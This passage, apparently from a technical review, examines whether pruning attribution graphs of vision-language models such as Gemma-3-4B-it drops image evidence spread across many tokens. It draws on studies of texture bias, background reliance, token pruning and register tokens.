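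All three models also generate pictures, which is a different task from answering questions about them. A generator's prompt specifies what to draw, whereas the evidence needed to answer a question such as "What is this fabric?" is in the photograph. Pruning may also differ in question-answering models. In their traces of Gemma, for example, Yang and colleagues delete edges whose absolute contribution is below a fixed cut-off, so the shares from *DifFRACT* do not apply to their graphs.

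### How images differ from text prompts

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares image and text inputs more directly, in question-answering models. The researchers gave three vision-language models five tasks in two forms, one with an image and one with a text containing the same information. In the counting task, the models saw either a picture of several objects or a list of their names. The researchers ranked attention heads and MLP neurons at each position by their estimated effect on the answer. They then looked for the smallest top-ranked set that preserved over 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the activations of all the others with those from a different prompt.

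The text tasks needed 7% of the components on average and the image tasks 15%. Nikankin and colleagues expected this difference because an image has more tokens to cover. They count a component separately at every position, so images also have a larger total, and the image tasks needed well over twice as many components. Keeping the same percentage for both would therefore preserve less of the model's performance on images. The result covers five tasks, including counting and arithmetic, but none that involved recognising a texture.

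Image tokens also resemble one another more than text tokens do. Lee, Jeong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between tokens entering a language model, where 1 means two vectors point the same way, in *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026). The average was 0.38 for image tokens and 0.04 for text tokens. According to *Script* (2025), a study of removing redundant image tokens, similarity is highest between neighbours, falls with distance, and rises again at long range. Similar tokens will tend to activate the same features, so a picture of denim can supply the same evidence many times, while a written description may supply it only once, in the word "denim".

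A model may need few of these repeated tokens if it is trained to work with fewer. Lee and colleagues group similar patches and train a model to read one token per group. With an average of 136.5 tokens instead of 576, accuracy on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about images, fell only from 78.5% to 78.2%. With 13.5 tokens it was still 75.3%. But a model trained on all 576 tokens may add up the repeated evidence, and deleting most of the copies from its graph would then remove most of the sum.

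Some weak image tokens may be unimportant. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) identifies a group of tokens that look alike whatever the image shows. Another group stays far from the text embeddings and may add little to the model's understanding. A long tail of small image contributions can therefore include tokens with almost no information about the picture. The amount of evidence in the tail can be measured only by its combined effect on the answer.

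Image and text also differ in the direction of attention. In a typical language model, a text token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, while in an image encoder every patch can attend to every other patch. Lee and colleagues found that patches become much more alike in the encoder's later layers, and they attribute this to repeated mixing by attention. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that image tokens already carry organised meaning when they enter the language model, whereas text tokens acquire theirs gradually. A graph of the language model alone therefore can't show which patches that meaning came from. However, two-way attention cannot explain the gap between the streams in *DifFRACT*, because text also has two-way attention in FLUX.1[schnell].

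A researcher can also identify a word in a prompt and replace it without changing the rest. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) studies how GPT-2 small compares years by giving it sentences about a war that began in 1741, then changing the year to 1701. The difference in the model's behaviour comes from a single digit. But replacing a single patch in a photograph of denim would not turn the fabric into corduroy. Nikankin and colleagues had a related problem when they compared their image and text circuits. They could not match positions in the text to patches in the image, so they had to ignore position for the parts that process the data. Swapping those parts between the image and text versions hurt performance badly, while swapping the parts that process the question had little effect.

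The differences between image and text evidence are matters of degree. A model can often tell that a letter is in French from almost any line, and its judgement that the letter is rude may rest on dozens of mildly unfriendly phrases. Evidence for the topic of a long document can be just as spread out. Pruning cut-offs can remove this evidence just as they can remove evidence of a cloth's weave. Some image evidence, however, is local. In traces of generated captions, *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that nouns and adjectives depend on a small subset of image regions. Pruning should remove less of the evidence needed to answer a question about the colour of one button than a question about the fabric, even though both come with an image.

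### When pooling misleads

Pooling works best when a feature has the same effect wherever it appears. If a feature contributes +3.0 from the left half of a picture and −2.9 from the right half, the pooled contribution is only +0.1, and pruning may remove one of the strongest influences on the target. The risk is lower for texture recognition, where a feature's contributions will usually have the same sign. It is higher for a question about which side of the cloth has the coarser weave, because the same feature may push the answer towards "left" when it appears on one side and towards "right" when it appears on the other.

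Mazur and colleagues recognise that pooling can hide cancellation, but say that it did not appear to be the limiting factor for their targets. The activation maps they keep show where a feature is active, but not whether it raised or lowered the target there, because activations are never negative. Storing the sum of the absolute contributions alongside the signed sum would be more informative. If both are 2.56, nothing has cancelled. If the absolute sum is 5.9 and the signed sum is 0.1, the reader knows to look at the separate positions.

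Haklay and colleagues measured the effect of this cancellation in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out who received a drink. They scored each edge by an estimate of how much the answer would change if the edge took its value from another prompt. They ranked the edges once by absolute scores summed over positions and examples, and once by adding the signed scores over positions first, which lets positive and negative scores cancel. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. Rankings made with one method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%, so cancellation had a real effect.

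They describe a second problem, overestimation, in which a pooled ranking can favour an edge with small effects at many positions over one with a large effect at a single position. When they ranked edges by the sum of absolute scores and by the largest score at any position, the top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% in the control. But a high rank is correct if the small effects do add up, and capturing such effects is the reason to pool scores for a texture. The comparison shows that the choice of ranking affects which edges rank highest, and the better choice depends on whether the task uses a total or one particular token.

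In the tasks Haklay and colleagues studied, position-aware circuits matched the full model's answers with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. A circuit that ignores position has to include each of its edges at every token, even if the model uses that edge at only one. There is less room to reduce the number of edges this way for a texture, because its evidence comes from most positions.

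Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans to handle prompts of different lengths. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both be labelled as the subject, although one has more tokens. The method adds up the signed scores within each span and keeps the totals separate, so positive and negative scores can still cancel within a span but not between spans.

The choice of spans affected the results. In the task about years, people designed spans that separated the first two digits from the last two. A language model designing spans without being told which tokens mattered put all four digits together, and the resulting circuits were less faithful at small sizes. The digits had different roles, and pooling them made those roles harder to separate.

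Regions of an image could serve as spans in the same way. A tool might pool the rib feature over the jacket, pool it separately over a denim bag in the background, and then prune the two totals. That would keep the combined evidence for each object and still show which one the answer relied on. Lee and colleagues construct groups of similar patches that could serve as regions, although they built them to shorten the model's input rather than to explain its answers. Grouping by similarity alone would also work poorly for some questions. If someone asks whether the left or right sleeve is more worn, grouping the sleeves because they look alike would make it impossible to compare them.

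## What published traces of vision-language models kept and left out

Yang and colleagues pruned their traces of Gemma-3-4B-it without first pooling features over image positions. Their evidence is mainly observational, as it is in most published work on models that answer questions about images. Researchers build a graph, read it, and test some of the features that survived pruning, but they rarely test what pruning removed.

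### The node budget

Yang and colleagues allowed at most 7,500 feature nodes per graph and used cumulative thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. The package page *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* lists the same three values as defaults, so the image traces had the same limits as an ordinary text prompt.

At 48 features in each of 34 layers, every token can have up to 1,632 active features. The following figures are arithmetic from these settings, not measurements:

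| Input | Tokens | Most features that can be active | Admitted by a cap of 7,500 | Admitted by a cap of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short text prompt | 10 | 16,320 | 46% | 100% |
| One image | 256 | 417,792 | 1.8% | 24% |

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the higher cap for text prompts of 8 to 20 tokens. With Gemma's settings, even a 20-token prompt has at most 32,640 active features, so the cap would exclude none of them.

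The cap keeps the features with the highest estimated influence, so 1.8% of the features may account for far more than 1.8% of the influence. But 38 features each active on 200 image tokens would exceed the cap. The 0.8 threshold then applies to the capped graph, so it guarantees nothing about features the cap excluded. After pruning, the graphs usually had under 2,000 features, which is fewer than eight per image token even if all of them were on image tokens.

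The budget is this small for practical reasons. A table of contributions between all 417,792 possible features would have about 175 billion entries, some 3,100 times as many as a table for 7,500 features. Tracing a simple question about an image already took Yang and colleagues 20 minutes on an H100 GPU. Collecting example inputs for the roughly 1,000 features in one graph took another 20 GPU hours.

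### Which features a person could label

A feature that survives pruning is of little use to a reader without a label. Yang and colleagues label features by looking at the inputs that activate them most. For an image token, they also multiply attention matrices from the last layers of the image encoder to make a heat map of the areas the token drew on. They include only the heads with the most focused attention, which makes the maps easier to read but underrepresents heads that average over a whole surface. Even with this selection, they found that the maps sometimes failed to pick out the relevant region.

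They report fine-grained visual patterns in early layers, including textures and digits. They believe these layers also contain patterns, colours and other subtle features, but say they lack a mature method for extracting them because the example images for such a feature often have nothing obvious in common. People assemble the final diagram by hand from features they can interpret, so a rib feature could survive pruning and still be missing from the diagram.

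The main examples in the paper by Yang and colleagues are a picture of Mars, a sea otter, a written sum and a hand. None is about a texture or a material. The researchers collected 30 more sea otter pictures, which made the features much easier to interpret. Collecting similar pictures works well when the researcher already knows what the features might represent.

Their interventions show that some of the surviving features affect the answer. In one, the researchers gave the model an image of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet". They then suppressed features for the appearance of Mars and activated features from a trace of Earth, and the output changed to match Earth. They ran these experiments with transcoders in place of the MLPs and judged the results qualitatively. They give no completeness scores, so the results don't show how much the features they left out contributed.

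### Near-duplicate visual features

Yang and colleagues often saw many near-duplicate visual features active in the same graph. They suspect this happens because their per-layer transcoders can't use one feature for a signal that several layers share. They think this may be a bigger problem for images, because image embeddings contain many features at once.

Duplicate features can make a strong signal look weak. If five near-identical features equally share the rib feature's total of 2.56 in the woven-fabric example, the graph has 1,280 edges of 0.002 instead of 256 edges of 0.01. Pooling over positions is then no longer enough, because it splits what was the strongest source into five sources of about 0.51 each, all ranked below three of the other nodes. A tool would also have to pool the duplicates. Yang and colleagues add up the contributions of similar features when they group them by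 hand, but only after pruning.

Some duplicates instead help each other survive pruning. If a feature in one layer activates a near-copy in the next, and that copy activates another, each can pass on the whole signal, so the influence score counts the same evidence several times. Yang and colleagues don't report how many duplicates they found or which kind was more common. The duplicates they saw had survived pruning, so their observation shows that duplicates exist but not that pruning removed others.

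*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, by Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, gives another reason to expect evidence to be split between features. Using 10,000 samples from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, they found that words occurring fewer than 20 times activated an average of 49.4 features per layer, compared with 35.4 for common words. An unusual word such as "corduroy" may therefore depend on more features than "shirt" does. But these counts don't show how much each active feature contributed.

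### Removing the highest-ranked patches

Damianos and colleagues also traced Gemma-3-4B-it, using transcoders they trained themselves. To find which parts of a picture supported a word, they scored each patch by adding up the contributions of all its features across all layers. Pooling over features while keeping positions separate reduces the problem of duplicates, but a texture spread over the whole picture still gives each patch a low score.

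They then removed the 1, 5 or 10 highest-scoring patches and measured the change in the word's probability. They compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which break down activations at a single point instead of approximating an MLP. In the examples they show, removing the patches the transcoders ranked highest lowered the probability more than removing those the autoencoders ranked highest. They do not report an average over the dataset or a comparison with randomly chosen patches. Random removal is a feasible control, since *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which prunes connections between attention heads and MLP blocks in vision transformers, includes a random baseline.

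Damianos and colleagues conclude from their circuit diagrams that nouns and adjectives depend on few image regions. The words they studied make this result more likely, because a noun such as "dog" usually refers to something in one part of the picture. Some adjectives, such as "striped" or "wooden", describe patterns or materials, but the paper does not report results for them separately.

Removing only the top patches also favours localised evidence. If each patch corresponds to one of Gemma's 256 image tokens, ten patches cover about 4% of the image and would hold only about that share of the evidence for an even texture. A large drop in probability shows that the ten patches matter, but the other 246 could matter too. Testing whether they do would require keeping the ten and removing the rest.

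Damianos and colleagues ran a control with questions that need no image, such as "What is 20 + 30?" They paired these questions with unrelated photographs and again removed the top-ranked patches. The output barely changed, and the graphs had few connections between the image and the answer. This is good evidence that the method doesn't find visual support everywhere. But a question about texture could produce the same result even though its answer depends on the image. Removing ten patches from a photograph of denim might change the output very little, because the remaining patches still show the texture. The control tests for false positives, so it doesn't test whether the method misses distributed evidence, which would be a false negative.

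In a separate experiment, they compared graphs for 50 correct answers and 100 hallucinated ones. Contribution entropy, which is higher when activation is spread more evenly over features, averaged 3.75 for correct answers and 3.71 for hallucinated ones. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to about 42 and 41 equally active features. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, and a classifier using the entropy and four other graph measures was only modestly successful at telling correct answers from hallucinated ones (an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance). The entropy is calculated over features and layers, not image patches, so it can't show whether correct answers draw on more of the image.

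### Evidence that passes through generated words

A picture can also affect an answer through words the model writes first. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and ranks whole tokens rather than features. In one example, the relevant evidence is an officer's cap, which affects the answer partly through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contribution, 51st by the strongest single path, and 2nd by the sum of all paths.

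The influence score in an attribution graph also sums over all paths, so it avoids part of this problem. But it covers only the paths to one output token, and words the model has already written enter the graph as text inputs. If a model writes "diagonal ribs" and then "denim", the graph for "denim" may show strong support from the word "ribs", while the visual evidence that led the model to write "ribs" is in a different graph. Yang and colleagues dealt with a small case of this when they traced "sea" and "otter" separately, because the animal's name is two tokens.

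Image evidence can also rank too low because it competes with text. In another example from Yuan and colleagues, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two earlier attribution methods put no image patches among the ten most important tokens. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question took up much of the ranking. The new method put seven image patches in the top ten.

Yuan and colleagues protect image evidence partly by rescaling its scores. They mask all the image tokens, then all the text tokens, then both, and measure how much less likely the model's response becomes. From these three results they estimate the image's share of the total effect, and multiply every image score by the same factor so that the scores match that share. Because this measures the image as a group, the estimate includes contributions too small to detect individually. Mazur and colleagues instead protect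 image evidence by using separate pruning thresholds for image and text.

The rankings also performed better when Yuan and colleagues removed tokens in ranked order. In tests that ranked image and text together, the area under the deletion curve fell by 18.0%, meaning the response degraded sooner.

However, another step in the method could remove the signal from an even texture. Before scoring an image token, Yuan and colleagues subtract the average of what all image tokens write through the same attention head, to isolate what is distinctive about each token. But in a close-up of evenly woven cloth, that average is most of the evidence. If every image token wrote the same vector, each would score zero, and rescaling would have no effect.

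### Transcoders inside image encoders

Yang and colleagues traced only the language model, so their graphs start from the image encoder's output. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, studied the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This encoder has a summary token alongside its patch tokens. To classify an image, CLIP compares the summary token's final vector with vectors for the class names.

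The researchers replaced the encoder's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, for the summary token only, for the patch tokens only, or for both. These are the classification accuracies when they replaced the MLPs in all 12 layers:

| Patch width and dataset | Original | Summary token only | Patch tokens only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels, CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.74% | 51.12% | 51.12% |
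| 32 pixels, ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.86% | 68.74% | 68.90% |
| 16 pixels, CIFAR-100 | 65.97% | 65.92% | 58.57% | 58.82% |
| 16 pixels, ImageNet-100 | 84.34% | 84.02% | 81.40% | 80.94% |

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders for the summary token alone left accuracy almost unchanged. This is a fairly easy test, because the patch tokens still went through the original MLPs and the summary token could collect their information through attention. When transcoders replaced the MLPs for the patch tokens as well, accuracy fell by 3 to 12 points.

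With 32-pixel patches, the transcoders explained about 90% of the variance in MLP outputs on both datasets, but the remaining errors affected every patch and accumulated from layer to layer. Replacing only the last five layers with transcoders caused almost no loss, so most of the loss came from errors that began in earlier layers. If early layers process much of the information about texture, some of that information may end up in an attribution graph's error nodes.

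Smaller patches reduced the drop in accuracy. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that a smaller patch contains less information, so its activations are easier to reproduce. But smaller patches also weaken each edge, so they could reduce transcoder error while increasing the loss from pruning.

They also ablated sources by contribution, but used whole layers rather than patches. For each picture, they ranked the layers by their contribution to the transcoders' reconstruction of the final MLP output. On ImageNet-100, removing the top layer lowered accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four layers gave 80.56%. On CIFAR-100, keeping only the top four lowered accuracy from 61.31% with the full reconstruction to 59.96%.

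These results show that a few layers supply most of what the final MLP output needs for classification, but not that the information comes from only a few patches. By the time a layer contributes to the summary token, attention may already have combined information from the whole image, so a large contribution could come from two patches or from all of them.

### What a missing region can mean

If a region is missing from a graph like those of Yang and colleagues, no single feature at those positions ranked high enough to survive pruning. The model may still have used the region, and how strongly its absence suggests otherwise depends partly on the prompt. If the prompt asked about the colour of one button and none of the button's image tokens appears in the graph, there is some reason to suspect that the model guessed, although the evidence could also be in error nodes. If the prompt asked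 about the fabric, the region could be missing whether or not the model used it, so its absence is little evidence either way.

The position of a surviving node can also be misleading. In Gemma's language model, image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so a token from the top left corner may collect evidence about the rest of the cloth before the question tokens attend to it. The graph would show a feature in that corner and could omit the other regions, even though their evidence influenced the answer.

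In their trace of a six-fingered hand, Yang and colleagues found no feature for six and suggested that the image encoder may not have represented the number properly. But the graph included at most 1.8% of the possible image features, so pruning could also explain the absence. A researcher could start to separate the two explanations by searching the excluded features and by adding up the contributions from all image tokens before applying the cap. A large total would show that the pruned graph had left out visual evidence. A small total would be stronger evidence that the image had little direct effect, provided that the error nodes were small and that positive and negative contributions had not cancelled out.

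## Texture and scene context: experiments that remove, shuffle or replace parts of images

Researchers can test what an answer depends on by changing part of the image and comparing the model's outputs, without building a graph. These experiments show that answers can depend on evidence spread across the image. But they can't show that a particular attribution graph lost that evidence, because the model may gather it into a few strong tokens before the graph begins.

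### Texture as an average over positions

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a texture by statistics of the whole image. They used VGG-19, a convolutional neural network (CNN) for recognising objects. A CNN applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, and each filter produces a map of its responses. For every pair of filters i and j in a layer, Gatys and colleagues multiplied the two responses at each position k and added up the products:

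G(i,j) = Σ F(i,k) × F(j,k), over all positions k

These sums form a Gram matrix, which does not include where anything was in the image. To test this description, the researchers started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of a real texture. For natural textures, the new images were almost indistinguishable from the originals. The method sometimes failed on very regular patterns such as brick walls.

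When an even texture such as cloth is described by sums over its whole area, cutting away a tenth of the cloth lowers every sum by about a tenth. The available evidence is therefore spread across the picture, although a model could still judge the cloth from a small sample.

The Gram matrix also suggests what pooling over positions would keep. Pooling adds up one feature at a time, much like averaging each filter's map. Gatys and colleagues found that matching only these averages, 1,024 numbers in all, produced interesting textures, but their best images also matched the sums for pairs of filters. Suppose a filter for diagonal lines and a filter for blue each respond at half of the positions. Their averages are the same whether the lines are blue or lie between the blue areas, and only the sum for the pair differs. If no single feature in a graph combines the two, pooling each one separately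 could keep both totals but lose the information about whether the lines are blue.

A classifier can also recognise most ordinary objects from texture statistics. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer and tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The correct label was among its five highest-scoring labels for 87.7% of the images, compared with 88.6% for the full network. But filters in late layers respond to large regions, so their Gram matrix can contain a good deal of information about shape.

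Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, strictly limited the size of those regions. Their networks, called BagNets, separately score small overlapping squares of a 224-pixel-wide image for every class, then average each class's scores over the image. With squares 33 pixels wide, the correct label was among the five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of images. This fell to 80.5% with squares 17 pixels wide, each covering about 0.6% of the image.

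By design, a BagNet can only add up local evidence. Its accuracy shows that such evidence is enough to classify most ImageNet images, but other networks may work differently. Brendel and Bethge found most of the evidence around the outlines of objects and in details such as an animal's eyes or legs, and very little in the background.

They also looked for similar behaviour in ordinary networks. When they replaced photographs with scrambled versions that had matching Gram statistics, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They then masked separate squares covering about a quarter of each image, one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, the sum of the individual effects correlated closely with the joint effect once the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. The correlation was weaker in deeper and more accurate networks. Even a high correlation is only partial evidence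 that the effects add up, because it would still be perfect if the joint effect were always twice the sum.

### The dispute over texture bias

BagNets can't use the overall shape of a large object, but most networks can. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture, using 1,280 images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The four networks' answers did so between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Training ResNet-50 on images with randomly replaced textures raised its figure to 81%, so its bias towards texture depended heavily on the training data.

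*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion. One objection is that the texture in the conflict images filled the background as well as the object, while the shape appeared only once. A CNN combines local evidence from all positions, so it may have predicted the texture's class because the texture covered more of the image.

Other experiments support this objection. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes replacing the background of the conflict images with white and then gradually restoring it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the strength of the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from only the background raises a model's shape score.

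This confound weakens the case for texture bias, but it is useful evidence that many background regions can together change an answer. It doesn't show how little each region contributed, because the background was faded everywhere at once.

Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time. They smoothed away fine texture with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the tiles. These are the shares of their original accuracy that people and models kept:

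| | Texture smoothed | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, the shapes of parts rather than whole objects. But the comparison is not quite even. By their own measures, nearly the same smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid cuts the image into tiles about 37 pixels wide, which would leave only 2% or 3% of a BagNet's 33-pixel squares intact. Some of the loss may therefore come from damage to small patterns along the cuts.

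For pruning, the number of small pieces of evidence the model adds up matters more than whether each piece counts as texture or local shape. Dozens of short outlines can be as spread out across an image as a weave. How much a model relies on texture also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing away texture substantially reduced performance on all five of their aerial and satellite image collections, where classes such as fields and residential areas have no typical outline. Naming a fabric from a close-up is probably more like these tasks than like recognising a cat.

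### Texture and shape in vision-language models

Vision-language models seem to favour shape over texture when the two conflict. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed a range of these models the images from Geirhos and colleagues and asked which object each image showed. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 52.9% to 73.8% matched the shape, depending on the model. CLIP, the image encoder in many of these models, scored about 60%. Since texture also filled the background of the images, these scores may underestimate the preference for shape.

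Changing only the wording moved the share of shape answers between 49% and 72%, with little change in accuracy. The model can therefore use different evidence from the same picture depending on the question, and a graph for "What is this object?" is weak evidence of how the model would identify the fabric.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, reach the opposite conclusion, that vision-language models rely more on texture. They used ordinary photographs and asked the models to name the object, then repeated the test with shuffled patches and with drawings that showed only edges:

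| Image | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5% | 68.1% | 60.0% |
| Patches shuffled | 65.2% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| Edges only | 52.4% | 53.2% | 50.1% |

The models lost more accuracy on edge drawings than on shuffled images. But the drawings also removed colour and looked unlike most training images, and shuffled patches can still contain recognisable parts of an object, so the results don't establish that texture matters more than shape. Two of the models lost only about 2 points when patches were shuffled, as one would expect if they added up local evidence with little regard to its position.

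The two studies also measure different things. A model may classify an image by its shape when shape and texture conflict, and still lose accuracy when texture is missing. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so neither reliably shows exactly how much newer models rely on shape versus texture.

### Backgrounds and whole scenes

Evidence for a scene can be harder to pool than evidence for a texture. Evidence for "beach" may come from sand, pale sky, water and a parasol, each of which activates different features. Summing each feature over all positions would combine the evidence from the sand but leave it separate from the evidence from the water, so a tool might need to pool over features as well.

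*Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced a standard way to measure how much image classifiers use the background. The method pastes the main object from one image onto the background of another, which is either from the same class or chosen at random. Both versions have cut-and-paste artefacts, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects whether the background fits the object. The paper also reports that classifiers could make accurate predictions from backgrounds alone.

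*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) applies a similar design to CLIP and the similar model SigLIP. In 23,176 composite images of birds, the researchers kept the bird, its position and its size the same, and replaced the land or water background with one of either the same type or the other type. In two versions of CLIP, changing the background type moved the lead of the originally predicted class 1.56 to 1.67 times as much as a same-type swap did. In SigLIP, the ratio was 1.39.

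The type of scene affected the scores, but swapping in a background of the same type still had 60% to 72% as much effect as swapping in a different type. Much of the change must therefore come from details of the particular background or from the editing itself. The researchers also caution that scene variation and compositing artefacts limit the causal conclusions that can be drawn from the experiment.

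In models that answer questions, background evidence can be useful without being necessary. When Chandhok and colleagues put the original object on a black background, InstructBLIP's accuracy went from 60.0% to 61.0%. On a white background, it fell to 56.1%. When they blacked out the object but kept its surroundings, accuracy was 41.7%, and when they also replaced the surroundings with white, it was 19.4%. The background therefore added over 22 points when the object's interior was missing, but at most 4 when the object was intact. A graph of the original photograph could leave out the background without omitting anything the model needed to answer.

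A background can also mislead. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA named 71% of objects correctly without their background and 62% with it, while the background helped InternVL. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object. It also includes images of the object alone on black, white or random noise, which helps distinguish the harm done by a misleading background from the loss of a helpful one.

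*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) describes the reverse experiment. Researchers erased every labelled instance of an object from a photograph and asked 30 vision-language models whether the object was there. A "yes" suggests that the model inferred the object from its surroundings, unless the edit left a shadow or other trace. A separate object detector still found the erased object in 20 of 100 images. Excluding those images lowered the average score for reliance on context from 0.274 to 0.228, so traces explained part of the effect but not most of it.

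Erasing an object had little effect on the models' answers to questions about the scene, such as whether the photograph was taken indoors. It changed the answers about as much as a placebo edit that repainted an object-sized piece of background. The rest of the picture must have contained enough evidence about the scene.

A single object can nevertheless provide much of the evidence for a scene. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, LLaVA and InternVL identified 96.2% and 97.0% of scenes, respectively, from full photographs. From one object on a blank background, they chose a plausible scene in about 85% of cases, but often not the actual one. A pruned graph that kept only the evidence from a stove might explain why the model considered a kitchen, but omit the evidence that it was a restaurant kitchen rather than a home kitchen.

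### Removing patches and image tokens

Vision transformers can classify an image correctly even when a large part of it is missing. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested models that divide an image into 196 patches, so dropping 100 patches removes 51% of the content. The researchers dropped patches at random, from the most salient areas, or from the background. DeiT, a family of vision transformers, withstood these losses better than ResNet-50.

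A model can still answer correctly after patches are removed, even if each of those patches made a small contribution to the answer. Suppose the model recognises denim from 256 patches that each contribute 0.01, and the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 3. Blanking half of the patches might reduce that lead by 1.28, leaving the answer correct. If any ten patches were enough for full support, the lead would stay at 3. Accuracy would be the same in both cases, so the researcher also has to look at the lead to tell whether the missing patches were redundant.

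Removing image tokens has a different effect from deleting their edges in an attribution graph. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so if a head attends evenly to 256 image tokens and 128 are removed, the weight on each remaining token doubles. If each token originally contributed 0.01, the remaining contributions rise to 0.02 and still sum to 2.56. Deleting the corresponding edges from the graph would remove 1.28 from that sum, because the graph keeps the attention weights frozen. A model can therefore work well with half its image tokens even though the graph of its original computation must include all of them to account for the answer.

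Some methods make vision-language models faster by removing image tokens, which also shows how much of the image input the models can do without. *EntropyPrune* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 98.8% of its performance with two-thirds of its image tokens removed. The loss was larger for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose average score on five benchmarks fell from 71.2% to 66.9% with a quarter of its tokens and to 62.4% with an eighth.

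Which tokens these methods keep seems to matter little in deep layers. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) finds that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none of the tested methods beat random removal from layer 21 onwards on one benchmark, and from layer 24 onwards on another that requires reading text in images. By then the image tokens may be interchangeable, or the model may already have moved the relevant information to the text tokens.

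Repeated random removal could help identify distributed evidence. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) uses ten random selections per question, each keeping 20% of the image tokens. Some questions got a correct answer with one selection and a wrong answer with another, which suggests that those answers depended on particular tokens. A question about a uniform texture should get a correct answer with almost any selection.

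When tokens are measured one at a time, the same token can look important or negligible depending on the context. *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) reports that one token in LLaVA-NeXT added 3.48 to the score for "soup" within its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, but only 0.30 within the whole image. An attribution graph ranks tokens by their effect on an answer about the whole image, so it would resemble the whole-image measurement.

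Some weak tokens that appear meaningless may still affect the answer, so dismissing them is also risky. In *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) protected such tokens while removing others from vision-language models. This sometimes maintained or even improved performance.

Most of these experiments remove tokens after the image encoder has mixed information between patches, so a model that works with 20% of its tokens may be using information from more than 20% of the image.

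### Global content held in a few tokens

This mixing is the main reason to doubt that pruning loses distributed evidence. If the encoder summarizes the scene in a few tokens, the summary can appear in the graph as a few strong nodes. In the woven-fabric example, three tokens contributing about 0.85 each could supply all of the image's support, and the 80% rule would keep all three.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) gives a reason to expect this. The researchers found that large vision transformers produce a few image tokens whose vectors have unusually high norms. Classifiers trained on a single one of these tokens recognised what the whole image showed much more accurately than classifiers trained on a single ordinary token. The researchers propose that the model identifies redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store global information.

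According to the summary in *Beyond Semantics* (2026), the outliers mostly occur in plain background areas and are poorly suited to predicting a patch's position or reconstructing its pixels. A graph might therefore show strong support for "denim" from a blank corner of the photograph, which a reader could easily mistake for an error.

The 2023 paper also proposes giving the encoder extra tokens, called registers, to use as storage instead, and discarding them at the end. If a vision-language model passed only the patch tokens from such an encoder to its language model, the registers would never appear in a graph of the language model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and moves the outliers' high norms to an added token without retraining. Whether global content reaches the graph in a few high-norm tokens may therefore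 depend on details of the encoder.

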